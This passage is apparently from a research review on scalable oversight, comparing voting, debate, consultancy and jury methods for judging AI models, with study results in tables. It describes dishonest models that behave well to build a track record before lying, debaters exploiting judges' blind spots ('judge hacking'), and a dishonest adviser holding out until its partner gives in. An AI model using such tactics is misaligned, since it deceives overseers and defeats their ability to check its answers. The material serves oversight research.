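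Three liars out of ten lowered the equal-weight group's score by between 8 and 28 points, so voting without discussion does not guarantee safety. Even the simple tally prevented most of this loss. MiniRep did clearly better than the tally on mathematics, but EigenTrust, another older method, matched MiniRep on programming, and the tally did slightly better than MiniRep on emotions.

Members can cheat such a system by behaving well first and lying later. In some tests, the dishonest members behaved well for 30 tasks before lying. On programming, groups of mostly strong models then scored 45% to 48% with equal weights and 81% to 82% with MiniRep. With TrueSkill, a rating system designed for online games, they scored 51% to 79%, depending on which members were dishonest. A track record helps against this tactic only if it changes quickly when a member's answers get worse.

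No method had access to the correct answers. A small language model, trained for the purpose, estimated the quality of each answer, so the records depend on the accuracy of its estimates. MiniRep used this model before the group decided as well as afterwards, and some of the gain on mathematics may come from that earlier check rather than from reputation. The method also requires information about which members share a model, and members must keep the same identity from task to task, because a liar could otherwise escape its record by returning under a new name.

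The members in these tests never debated, and Zhang and colleagues applied every method to the same first answers. The results therefore show how to improve a vote, but not whether a track record still helps after dishonest members have had a chance to influence the others.

### Overturning the majority

Another remedy is to let the group debate and then decide whether to accept the majority's answer. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studied debates among GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,754 questions. After two rounds, the models were still split two to one on 686 questions, and the dissenter was right on 175 of those. Always choosing the correct side would have raised accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%.

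The large number of splits contrasts with the near-unanimity Shu found. The tasks and models differed, and so did the instructions. He and colleagues told one of their three models to resist conformity, and asked all three to state whether they had changed their minds and why.

They then trained a small statistical program to predict from the record of a debate whether the dissenter was right. It used 22 features, such as how often members endorsed each side's reasoning, whether the dissenter brought in new arguments, and whether anyone had switched sides without giving a reason. The program overturned the majority 48 times and was right 39 times, which raised accuracy by 1.7 points. The researchers adjusted how readily the program overturned the majority separately for each set of questions, using the same questions on which they measured the gain. With one setting for all six sets, the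 gain was 1.1 points.

GPT-4o did worse when it read the same debates and decided for itself. It recovered 70 right answers but overturned 94 correct majorities, so accuracy fell by 1.4 points. Letting a model overrule the majority saved the group in MADBench, and the results differ because of how often the majority was right. When honest members split, the majority was right about three times in four, so a judge needs a good reason to overrule it. When three of five members are liars who agree, the majority is always wrong, so overruling it can't lose a right answer. A group that doesn't know whether its majority is honest can't tell which situation it is in.

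All the members in these debates were honest, but a liar might be able to exploit the method, because the program rates a dissenter as more credible if it never wavers and keeps bringing new arguments. In several of its nine mistakes, the program was misled in this way by a dissenter who was sincere but wrong and argued just as a correct one would.

### Scoring the whole debate

The last round of a debate may not reflect what members thought at the start, so *FREE-MAD* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2025) scores every answer given during the debate. An answer gains points when a member first gives it, keeps it or switches to it, and loses points when a member abandons it. Later rounds count for less. If three of four members start with the right answer and one of them then switches to the fourth member's wrong answer, the last round is a tie, but the right answer still scores higher.

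The researchers also told some groups to look for flaws in one another's reasoning and to change an answer only if it was clearly wrong. After one round of debate, average accuracy on eight sets of questions was as follows.

| Instructions to members | Vote on the last round | Score for the whole debate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.1% | 61.4% |
| Resist conformity | 55.7% | 64.4% |

The scoring rule accounted for most of the improvement, adding 7 to 9 points, while the new instructions added 2 to 3. On questions of logic and specialist knowledge, the scoring rule worked better with ordinary debate than with the new instructions, because models that lacked the relevant knowledge tended to change their answers at random when told not to conform.

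Much of the gain may come from giving first answers more weight. In a debate of one round, a first answer counts in full and anything a member does afterwards counts for half. If nobody changes their answer, the score gives the same winner as an immediate vote. Cui and colleagues observe that first answers are sometimes better than the debated ones, but their comparison includes only votes taken after the debate. Most of the groups also had four members, so a vote could tie and be decided by chance.

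The scoring rule treats a change of mind as a sign of progress. That is reasonable in an honest group, but if a liar persuades someone to abandon the right answer, the rule lowers the right answer's score and raises the wrong one's. Cui and colleagues tested what they call security by cutting some members off from the others' messages. Accuracy fell by up to 20% when the group voted and hardly at all when it used the scoring rule. In some cases it rose, because the isolated members didn't see the others' wrong answers. This test had no dishonest members, so it isn't evidence that the method resists them.

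### Which comparisons favor voting

| Experiment | Dishonest members | Vote before any debate | What the comparison favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wynn and colleagues | No | Yes | Voting, in 21 of 30 cases |
| Shu | No | Yes | Neither on accuracy; voting if disagreement is useful as a warning |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | No | Debate over a single model, on false documents only |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Yes, but no debate | Track records over equal votes |
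| He and colleagues | No | No | Selective overruling over a vote after debate |
| Cui and colleagues | No | No | Scoring over a vote after debate |

For honest groups, the evidence leans towards voting immediately rather than debating first. Earlier experiments by Choi and colleagues pointed the same way, and their model predicts that exchanging answers adds nothing on average. Debate sometimes does better, but usually only slightly, and it removes the disagreement that would show where the group might be wrong, so a group that debates should record its first answers.

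It is not yet clear whether voting or debate works better for groups with dishonest members. When three of five members are coordinated liars, a simple majority vote must fail, and the process in MADBench is clearly better. But the debate itself may have contributed little to that result. Hardly any honest members changed a right answer to a wrong one, and the orchestrator might have chosen just as well from the first answers and the evidence behind them. Liu and colleagues tested one to three rounds of debate but not zero. A test with zero rounds, in which the answer is chosen once by majority vote and once by the orchestrator, would separate the effect of discussion from the effect of weighing evidence.

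## Whether debate makes judges more accurate

The basic test of debate is whether judges are right more often with a debate than without one. Experiments since 2022 have produced conflicting results. They differ in whether the judge lacked access to a text or lacked an ability, and in what they compared debate with.

### Debates about short stories

Most of the early experiments used QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long passages, mainly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Readers can find the answers given enough time, but often miss them when hurried. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, paid writers to argue for the right answer to each question and for a tempting wrong one, supporting each argument with up to three short excerpts. They then gave 194 online workers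 90 seconds with each story to choose between the two answers. The workers saw either the story alone, the story and the excerpts, or the story, the excerpts and the arguments. The excerpts made them more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further.

One possible reason was that the two arguments didn't respond to each other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes for each judgement. Judges chose the right answer 75% of the time with the story and excerpts alone, and 72% of the time when they also had the arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that could be due to chance. Arguments also made no clear difference when the researchers changed the scoring to favour abstaining whenever judges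 were less than 75% sure.

### Hiding the text

Michael and colleagues did not let judges read the story, while the debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, could read all of it. Judges saw only the question, two possible answers, the debaters' arguments and short quotations from the story that the software marked as genuine. They were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, where the expert had no opponent. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4 for consultancies.

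When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after a consultancy. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did and often repeated quotations it had already used. As a dishonest consultant, it fooled the judge only 13% of the time, compared with 40% for humans.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) improved debates between AI models. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of its argument, and the researchers kept the one that a model standing in for the judge rated most persuasive. The judges again could not see the story. Guessing between the two answers would be right 50% of the time.

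| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were. More persuasive consultants made the AI judge less accurate, but more persuasive debaters made it more accurate, because persuasion helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one. The debate result is encouraging for a method that would reward models for winning. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained the models instead of selecting their best arguments. Training debaters to win made judges more accurate, but the researchers found no such benefit from training consultants to persuade.

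### Finding quotations or checking reasoning

In these experiments, the debaters had an advantage because they could read a text that the judge couldn't see. That kind of gap may be unusually easy to close. The shopkeeper with the long lease, for example, understands clause 92 as soon as a debater quotes it. But a shopkeeper who has read the whole lease might still not know whether renting out one counter legally counts as subletting. Quoting the clause won't help then, because the shopkeeper needs to follow a legal argument. People supervising a highly capable AI system would often face this second kind of problem.

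The first experiment by Parrish and colleagues supports this worry, since the excerpts helped its judges but the arguments didn't. Khan and colleagues also limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence. Without genuine quotations, they point out, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which its answer was right, and the judge couldn't tell.

Finding quotations can't be the whole explanation, though. In the human experiment by Michael and colleagues, consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did (5.8% compared with 3.5%), yet the consultants' judges were less accurate. The opponent in a debate helped partly by bringing out the right quotations. In 52% of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Michael and colleagues also suggest that a claim becomes more credible when an informed opponent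 can't refute it. This would be a real advantage of debate, but the questions were about stories that judges could understand once they saw the right passage.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine sets of questions. Three came with an article that only the debaters could read. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and the judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a much weaker model, to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

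When the article was hidden, debate made every judge except Gemma more accurate than answering alone. Simply giving the judge the article worked better still. On the text questions with nothing hidden, the results depended on the judge:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | Slightly more accurate |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No clear difference |
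| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Less accurate |

Kenton and colleagues give most weight to the two judges of intermediate ability. Gemma was probably too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged debates between copies of itself, which were no more capable than it was. The researchers also suspect that ordinary training prepares models to answer questions but not to judge arguments. People may therefore gain more from debate than these results suggest. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that debate improved on people's initial beliefs, while most AI judges showed no comparable gain.

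### A consultant who has to lie

Debate beat consultancy on all nine sets of questions, but the setup put consultancy at a disadvantage. The consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would be right only 50% of the time. When Gemini 1.5 Pro could choose which answer to defend, it chose correctly on 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden from the judge, and a judge who always believed it would have matched that accuracy.

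Forced consultancy therefore makes debate look better than open consultancy would, where the model chooses which answer to defend. Kenton and colleagues call it a weak baseline for this reason. Michael and colleagues had chosen it as a worst case, and so that judges would start with the same even odds on each answer in consultancy as in debate. It remains a reasonable comparison for someone worried about manipulation, but open consultancy is more informative for a developer deciding whether debate would improve feedback on a model's ordinary answers.

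Kenton and colleagues approximated open consultancy by keeping only the sessions in which the consultant defended the answer it would have chosen. For debate, they looked at whether the judge sided with the debater that had been assigned the answer it would have chosen. In this comparison, debate no longer led in overall accuracy. Judges did better with consultancy on tasks where an article was hidden from them. On other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with either method, and weaker judges did better with consultancy.

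However, judges made different mistakes in the two settings. In consultancy, they were about as likely to believe the model when it was wrong as when it was right. In debate, they rejected some right answers but were much better at noticing wrong ones. This matters if the verdict is used as a training reward, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

### When a critic helps

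In May 2026 Elasky and colleagues tested debate without either of these advantages. The judge saw the whole problem, and no model had to defend an answer it thought was wrong. A strong model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. In the debate version, another copy of that model acted as critic and explained why it agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers could check this by running the program or comparing the puzzle solution with the known answer.

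They scored the judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. For each verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", the F1 score combines how often the judge is right when giving that verdict with the share of solutions deserving that verdict that receive it. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores, and it penalises a judge who approves every solution. If 70% of the solutions are correct, such a judge is right 70% of the time but gets a macro-F1 of 41 out of 100.

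The table shows how much debate changed the score compared with open consultancy. The last column, based on a review of transcripts, gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the solution itself.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in score | Judge checked: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
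| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

Debate clearly helped in the first three pairings and had no detectable effect in the last two. Where it helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many of the right ones as they did without debate. The size of the gain depended partly on the prompt. With a simpler prompt, the first pairing gained 7.3 points instead of 14, because its judge did better in consultancy.

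Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that separated the successes from the failures. The first is that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two failed pairings, the critic was no better at this than a judge who had only read the solution, so the judge could learn little from it. The debaters in all five pairings were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage alone wasn't enough.

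The second condition is that the judge must check what the critic says. If the critic claims that a program fails when its input is an empty list, the judge should work through the program with an empty list rather than decide whether the proposer or the critic sounds more reliable. The judge gpt-oss-20B usually checked solutions when there was only a proposer, but mostly stopped doing so once a critic was added.

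Both conditions held in all three successful pairings and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether one condition would be enough without the other. Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), which the same researchers rewrote in June, adds a mathematics test and describes the split as a threshold, with debate helping only judges who are capable enough. The results of Kenton and colleagues look similar, since debate did not help a very weak judge or a judge whose debaters were no stronger than it was. But those debaters had to defend assigned answers, and Elasky and colleagues caution that the two conditions may not apply to that kind of debate.

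The experiment tests how well debate corrects honest mistakes, but it provides little evidence about manipulation, because the critic was free to agree and nobody instructed it to mislead. In the successful pairings, the judge's score ended up within 3 points of the critic's, which suggests that the judge gained mainly by adopting the critic's assessment. A developer who trusted the critic could get nearly the same result by asking it directly. The judge is useful if the critic might lie, but how well it protects the developer then depends on whether it checks false objections as carefully as it checked honest ones.

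### Why rebuttals added nothing

The critic's opening statement produced the whole gain. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later speeches, the judges in the successful pairings gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. Once a judge has checked a specific objection, hearing the two sides argue about it rarely adds anything, and further objections don't help a judge who won't check the first one. One independent critique may therefore be enough for judging a single answer, and it requires less work than a full debate. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant did not close the gap with debate, because the second consultant supplied more advocacy but no independent check.

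Kenton and colleagues also found no significant effect when they cut their debates from three rounds to one. Extra rounds may matter more in human debates about a story hidden from the judge. In a quarter of the mistaken verdicts that Michael and colleagues examined, the judge had stopped after the first round, before either debater could reply. A reply in those debates could show the judge a new passage, whereas the judges in the programming and puzzle experiments already had all the evidence.

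The debaters in these experiments argued freely about the whole answer, so the results are not evidence against the recursive protocols. Barnes, Christiano and their team had already found in 2019 that dishonest people could evade pressure in such free-form debates. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) also examines this format. A fair test of recursion would need problems too large for the judge to check in one step, because smaller problems leave nothing to narrow down in later rounds.

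### Widening the gap

Debate is meant for supervising models much stronger than the judge, so success with slightly stronger models may not carry over. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how debate outcomes change with the general capability of the judge and the debaters. In debates over TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to test whether models answer truthfully, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at winning over the judge. One would expect this if the two debaters are equally capable, because a debater that is better at lying then faces an opponent that is better at exposing lies.

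According to a summary by Elasky and colleagues, Engels and colleagues compared debate with three other oversight games: the party game Mafia, a search for hidden backdoors in code, and a war game. They used Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, to measure the gap in skill between the overseer and the system it supervised. At a given gap, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but in all four games it succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

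The evidence on stronger debaters is therefore mixed. Khan and colleagues found that stronger debaters made judges clearly more accurate when the text was hidden from them, while Kenton and colleagues found a smaller, less consistent benefit across a wider range of tasks. Weak judges are a more consistent problem, since they gained least in nearly all of these experiments. The favorable result on TruthfulQA also assumes that both debaters try to defeat each other instead of colluding.

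### Advisers who cooperate

Some researchers doubt that competition is the best way to use two strong models. The alternatives are hard to compare, and *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that experiments designed around debate don't generalise to other methods. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested one alternative directly against debate.

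In their protocol, published in July 2026, two models that have given different answers look for the crux, the premise or step that explains their disagreement. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They continue for up to five turns, stopping if they agree, and a weaker model, the judge, reads the exchange and gives the final answer. The researchers used 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and one was right. They also tried an ordinary debate, in which neither model could change its answer, and a version in which the judge read independent arguments from both.

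| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19% | 20% | 20% |
| Independent arguments | 59% | 55% | 57% |
| Debate | 52% | 46% | 49% |
| Cooperation | 57% | 68% | 62% |
| Better adviser alone | 64% | 65% | 65% |

One of the two advisers was always right, so a judge choosing between them at random would have scored 50%. Debate did no better than that on average, and worse than showing the judge two independent arguments. Cooperation did much better with one pair of advisers and slightly worse than independent arguments with the other. On average, it was less accurate than trusting the better adviser, although a developer would have to know in advance which one that was.

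The judge contributed very little to the success of cooperation. The advisers agreed on 98% of the questions, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the two judges, accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. Cooperation is therefore closer to a group debate between two models than to a judged debate. It helped the weakest judges most. With GPT-4o and Claude as advisers, stronger judges did about 3 to 4 points better with ordinary debate, perhaps because they could evaluate the competing arguments themselves.

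When the advisers agreed on a wrong answer, the judge almost never caught the error. Jiang and colleagues call these cases "agreement traps", and they account for nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's errors. The way the advisers switched answers helps explain them. When its partner disagreed, GPT-4o switched 87% of the time if its own answer was wrong and 86% of the time if it was right, so whether it switched had almost nothing to do with which answer was correct. Kimi did better, giving up wrong answers 48% of the time and right ones 27%.

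Jiang and colleagues assume that both advisers are honest and consider their cooperative protocol and debate similarly vulnerable if one isn't. But cooperation may well be more vulnerable. A dishonest adviser could refuse to change its answer until its partner gives in, which a partner like GPT-4o would usually do at the first opportunity. The judge would then see two experts in agreement. In a debate, the honest side has to keep defending the right answer, so the judge at least hears a case for it.

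## Judges' prior beliefs, and whether panels correct them

In most experiments so far, judges began with little idea of the answer. In practice, judges often begin with an opinion. If that opinion is wrong, a dishonest debater can build on the judge's mistake instead of having to create one.

### Predictable mistakes

A panel can correct random mistakes fairly easily. If nine judges each have an independent 20% chance of misreading a clause, the majority will be wrong only about 2% of the time. But if all nine misread double negatives, the majority will be wrong about any clause that contains one, and adding more judges who make the same mistake won't help.

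**Judge hacking** means winning by exploiting predictable errors like this rather than by being right. Recursive debates are vulnerable to it because the debaters influence which question the judge finally answers. Suppose the judge of the ledger debate would read 1,023 of the 1,024 invoices correctly but would misread the £10 on invoice 612 as £70. Alice overstates the total by £60 and attributes the whole excess to that invoice. Bob correctly traces the error there, but the judge reads £70 and wrongly sides with Alice.

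Alice doesn't have to plan this, because training rewards whatever wins and can lead a model to a judge's weak spots by trial and error. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes judge hacking as the default result of training models by debate unless developers restrict what the debaters can do.

UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists prior opinions, limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic error in human feedback.

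### Juries with different blind spots

According to a summary by Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues that diverse juries could reduce the danger. If jurors make different mistakes, a debater who exploits one juror's blind spot still has to convince the others.

Suppose each of five jurors is wrong about 10% of claims, and their errors are independent. Then at least three of them will be wrong about the same claim only 0.9% of the time. With five copies of one juror, the figure stays at 10%. A diverse jury thus gives a liar far fewer claims to exploit, but a debater who can steer the argument towards one of those claims will still win. Voudouris, Witte and Akata therefore consider it crucial to test juries on the claims a hostile debater could reach, not only on typical ones.

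They leave open how much weight a juror's confidence should carry, how diverse a jury needs to be, whether jurors should talk to one another, and whether juries should mix people and AI systems.

### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

In May 2025 UK AISI published a proposal by Irving that changes the rules of debate instead of the judge. It assumes that people answer at most a small share of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Bob may pick up to that share of questions and change the human answers to them however he likes. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive any such change.

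In the ledger debate, if Bob may overrule one answer in 1,024, he can restore the £10 on invoice 612 and defeat Alice's lie. But he can also defeat an honest Alice by inventing a lower figure for any invoice, because the total depends on all of them. The rule therefore favors arguments that still hold when a few answers are wrong, much as the stability requirement does. If 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion and Bob may overrule a tenth of the answers, he can remove at most nine of the supporting papers, which leaves 57, still a majority.

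Bob can't list every question he would overrule, because the list would be far too long. Irving suggests saving a copy of him before the debate and asking the copy about each question as it comes up. Developers could also test the copy on sample questions to check that it doesn't overrule too many. But the copy would need to have worked out a great deal in advance.

A harder problem is deciding which questions the error rate should cover. A person who is right about 99% of ordinary questions may be wrong about most of the unusual ones that trained debaters steer towards. Developers can observe which questions come up in trained debates, but would still have to assume that people rarely get those questions wrong.

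In the comments, a reader pointed out that the rule might give Bob too much power over narrow topics. If he may overrule 1% of people's answers, and less than 1% of the questions are about subletting, he can overrule every answer about the shopkeeper's lease. Another reader asked how anyone could set the limit without knowing the right answers. One reply suggested having larger teams of experts recheck some answers. Another option was to raise the limit until the system stopped making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly.

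### Contested claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate with judges who held real and opposing opinions. They chose 68 judges from 650 candidates. Half held mainstream scientific views about COVID-19 and half were sceptical of those views. The judges decided whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against scientific papers.

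GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Both the debaters and the consultant could cite relevant sources. Each session had three rounds, in which the judge could ask questions. The table shows how often judges were right before and after the sessions, with 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
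| Mainstream | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| Sceptical | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |
| All | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |

Debate helped both groups equally. Its advantage over consultancy was clear for mainstream judges, but for sceptics the difference was smaller and could be due to chance. Consultancy did the most damage when the consultant argued for a wrong answer and the judge had started with the right one. Only 49% of those judges kept the right answer. Having an opponent reduced this damage. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 9% of debates, compared with 23% of consultancies.

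The study provides less evidence about overcoming false beliefs than its design suggests. Before the sessions, sceptics were nearly as accurate as mainstream judges, so a judge's general view of COVID-19 was a poor predictor of mistakes about these claims. Among judges who began wrong and very confident, debate corrected 33% and consultancy 42%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Rahman and colleagues also gave AI judges personas that imitated people's backgrounds and beliefs about COVID-19. These judges were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for AI judges without personas. But the models may have learned many of the facts in training, so their final accuracy doesn't show how much the debates helped. The researchers also tested AI judges, but not people, on claims about climate change.

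### Expecting the AI to be right

Judges also have prior beliefs about the system they are supervising. When a consultant is wrong half the time, a judge gains nothing by trusting it. In ordinary use, people know that a model is usually right, so they may stop checking it.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied people in this position. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered difficult questions with help from GPT-3.5. They were right 69% of the time and the model alone 75%, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. People who also read a short argument for each possible answer scored 73%, which was not clearly different from the model's score.

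In the main experiment, 106 people assessed GPT-4's answers to questions about law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. They could check the answers online, but doing so made them more confident in the model even when it was wrong. Having the same model suggest what to look up gave no overall advantage. Recchia and colleagues did not test multi-round debates, so an opponent who keeps challenging the wrong answer might still help.

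### Correcting a false belief

In October 2026 Carro and colleagues published an experiment in which people's prior beliefs strongly predicted their mistakes. It involved 507 people and ten scientific topics, including supersonic aircraft, exoplanets and nuclear fusion. The researchers chose topics with factual answers so they could measure accuracy, and balanced the groups so that about half the judges began with a false general belief.

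For example, a judge might believe that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. That judge would probably doubt that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and find it easier to believe that the government only funded research and gave up. The judge chose between these two statements, read a debate and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the statements over three rounds, without knowing what the judge believed. Each person judged only one debate.

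| Judges' general belief | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| False | 20% → 44% | 38% → 34% |
| True | 62% → 70% | 60% → 58% |
| All | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

The debate group had 92 people, so the overall gain amounts to 15 more right answers. Of the 54 people who began with the wrong answer, 19 switched to the right one, while 4 of the other 38 switched to the wrong one. If everyone had just guessed again, people who began with the right answer would have switched at about the same rate as those who began with the wrong one. The gain remains statistically significant after a correction for the many tests the researchers ran (p = 0.028).

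Debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain. The 80 people in the consultancy group began with higher accuracy, and the 9-point difference in final scores could be due to chance in groups this small. The gains within each belief group are also not statistically significant after correction. People who began with a false general belief were still wrong more often than right.

Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, while their accuracy fell slightly. After a debate, average confidence rose from 58 to 68, and accuracy rose too.

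Another 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a different part of the same topic. They were right 58% of the time, which is not clearly better than guessing. It is therefore unclear whether debate corrected the underlying belief or only the answer to one question. Domain experts had not checked the statements, so some answers the researchers counted as right may be open to dispute.

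### The same debates with AI judges

Carro and colleagues gave the debates to eight AI models. They tested each model both with its ordinary knowledge and with an instruction to hold a true or a false general belief.

| Judge | Ordinary knowledge | Assigned beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 90% | 52% → 53% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% → 96% | 53% → 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% → 91% | 50% → 60% |
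| GPT-4o | 86% → 85% | 54% → 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 52% → 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% → 63% | 53% → 51% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% → 59% | 63% → 44% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% → 48% | 44% → 40% |

Three gains are statistically significant after correction: GPT-5.2's with ordinary knowledge, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's and GPT-4o's with assigned beliefs. Gemma's loss with ordinary knowledge and Qwen's with assigned beliefs are also significant.

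One explanation is that the stronger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so a debate could add little. Assigned beliefs are a poor substitute for real ones, because the model was instructed both to answer from a given perspective and to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough. A model that kept a false belief may have been following the first instruction.

The three small models at the bottom of the table also favored whichever argument they read first. With ordinary knowledge, Llama was right 83% of the time when the correct argument came first and 42% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 68% and 27%. With these judges, a debater that could choose to go first would have a large advantage over its opponent without improving its argument. Swapping the order, as Kovařík and Carey recommend, reveals this bias. Claude Sonnet 4 did not show it in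 the researchers' tests.

### Panels of people

To study voting, Carro and colleagues combined the answers of people who had separately judged the same debate into 72 groups of three. They counted each group's answers both by simple majority and by giving more weight to confident members. After answering, many of these people had also discussed the question, either with one another for up to ten minutes or with two AI judges who took opposite sides.

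| Procedure | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | |
| Discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two AI judges | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The figures for votes are numbers of groups, while those for discussions are numbers of individuals. Only the gains from the two kinds of vote are statistically significant after correction. Weighted voting beat a simple majority by two groups out of 72, so its advantage could easily be due to chance.

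Condorcet's theorem explains why voting helped after the debate but not before it. If three independent judges are each right only 45% of the time, their majority is right only about 43% of the time. Voting amplifies the judges' existing tendency, so it helps only if the debate has first made the average judge more likely to be right than wrong. In groups where most members began with a false general belief, the weighted vote was right only 44% of the time even after the debate.

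Discussion among people did not improve their accuracy, but it raised their average confidence from 66 to 71. The small gain from discussion with AI judges could be due to chance.

Weighting judges by confidence makes sense only if confident judges are right more often. Among people who had read a debate, those with confidence of at least 85 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% overall. But the consultancy results show that a persuasive adviser can raise confidence without improving accuracy, so a manipulator could exploit confidence weighting too. The method is even less suitable for AI judges with assigned beliefs, because their confidence depended more on whether an answer fitted the belief than on whether it was right.

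### Panels of AI judges

Each AI panel had three or seven members with assigned beliefs, and either the true or the false belief had a majority of one. Some panels used only copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while others used five different models and gave each member a different persona. The table shows how discussion changed the panels' accuracy after they had read a debate.

| Panel | After the debate | After discussion |
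|---|---|---|
| Three copies, required to agree | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Three copies | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Seven copies | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Three diverse judges | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Seven diverse judges | 58.3% | 64.3% |

Only the loss in the first row and the gain in the last remain significant after correction. The harm from forced agreement occurred in panels where most members held the true belief. The majority in these panels was right 93% of the time before discussion, and the panel was right 82% of the time afterwards. The researchers counted panels that failed to agree as wrong, which explains part of the fall. Three copies that voted without discussion did better, at 54%, or 55% when the vote was weighted by confidence, but neither was a significant improvement on their accuracy before the debate.

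Conformity explains much of this pattern. In panels of three copies, a judge in the minority changed its answer during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for a judge in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%. The next table shows how often minority judges changed their answers, by assigned belief.

| Panel | Minority judge with the true belief | Minority judge with the false belief |
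|---|---|---|
| Three copies | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three diverse judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven diverse judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels of identical copies, judges who were right yielded more often than judges who were wrong, even though they had reported more confidence. This difference may be due to chance, but it is no evidence that the truth had an advantage. In diverse panels, judges who were wrong yielded more often. The contrast between diverse and identical panels is statistically significant for seven judges but not for three.

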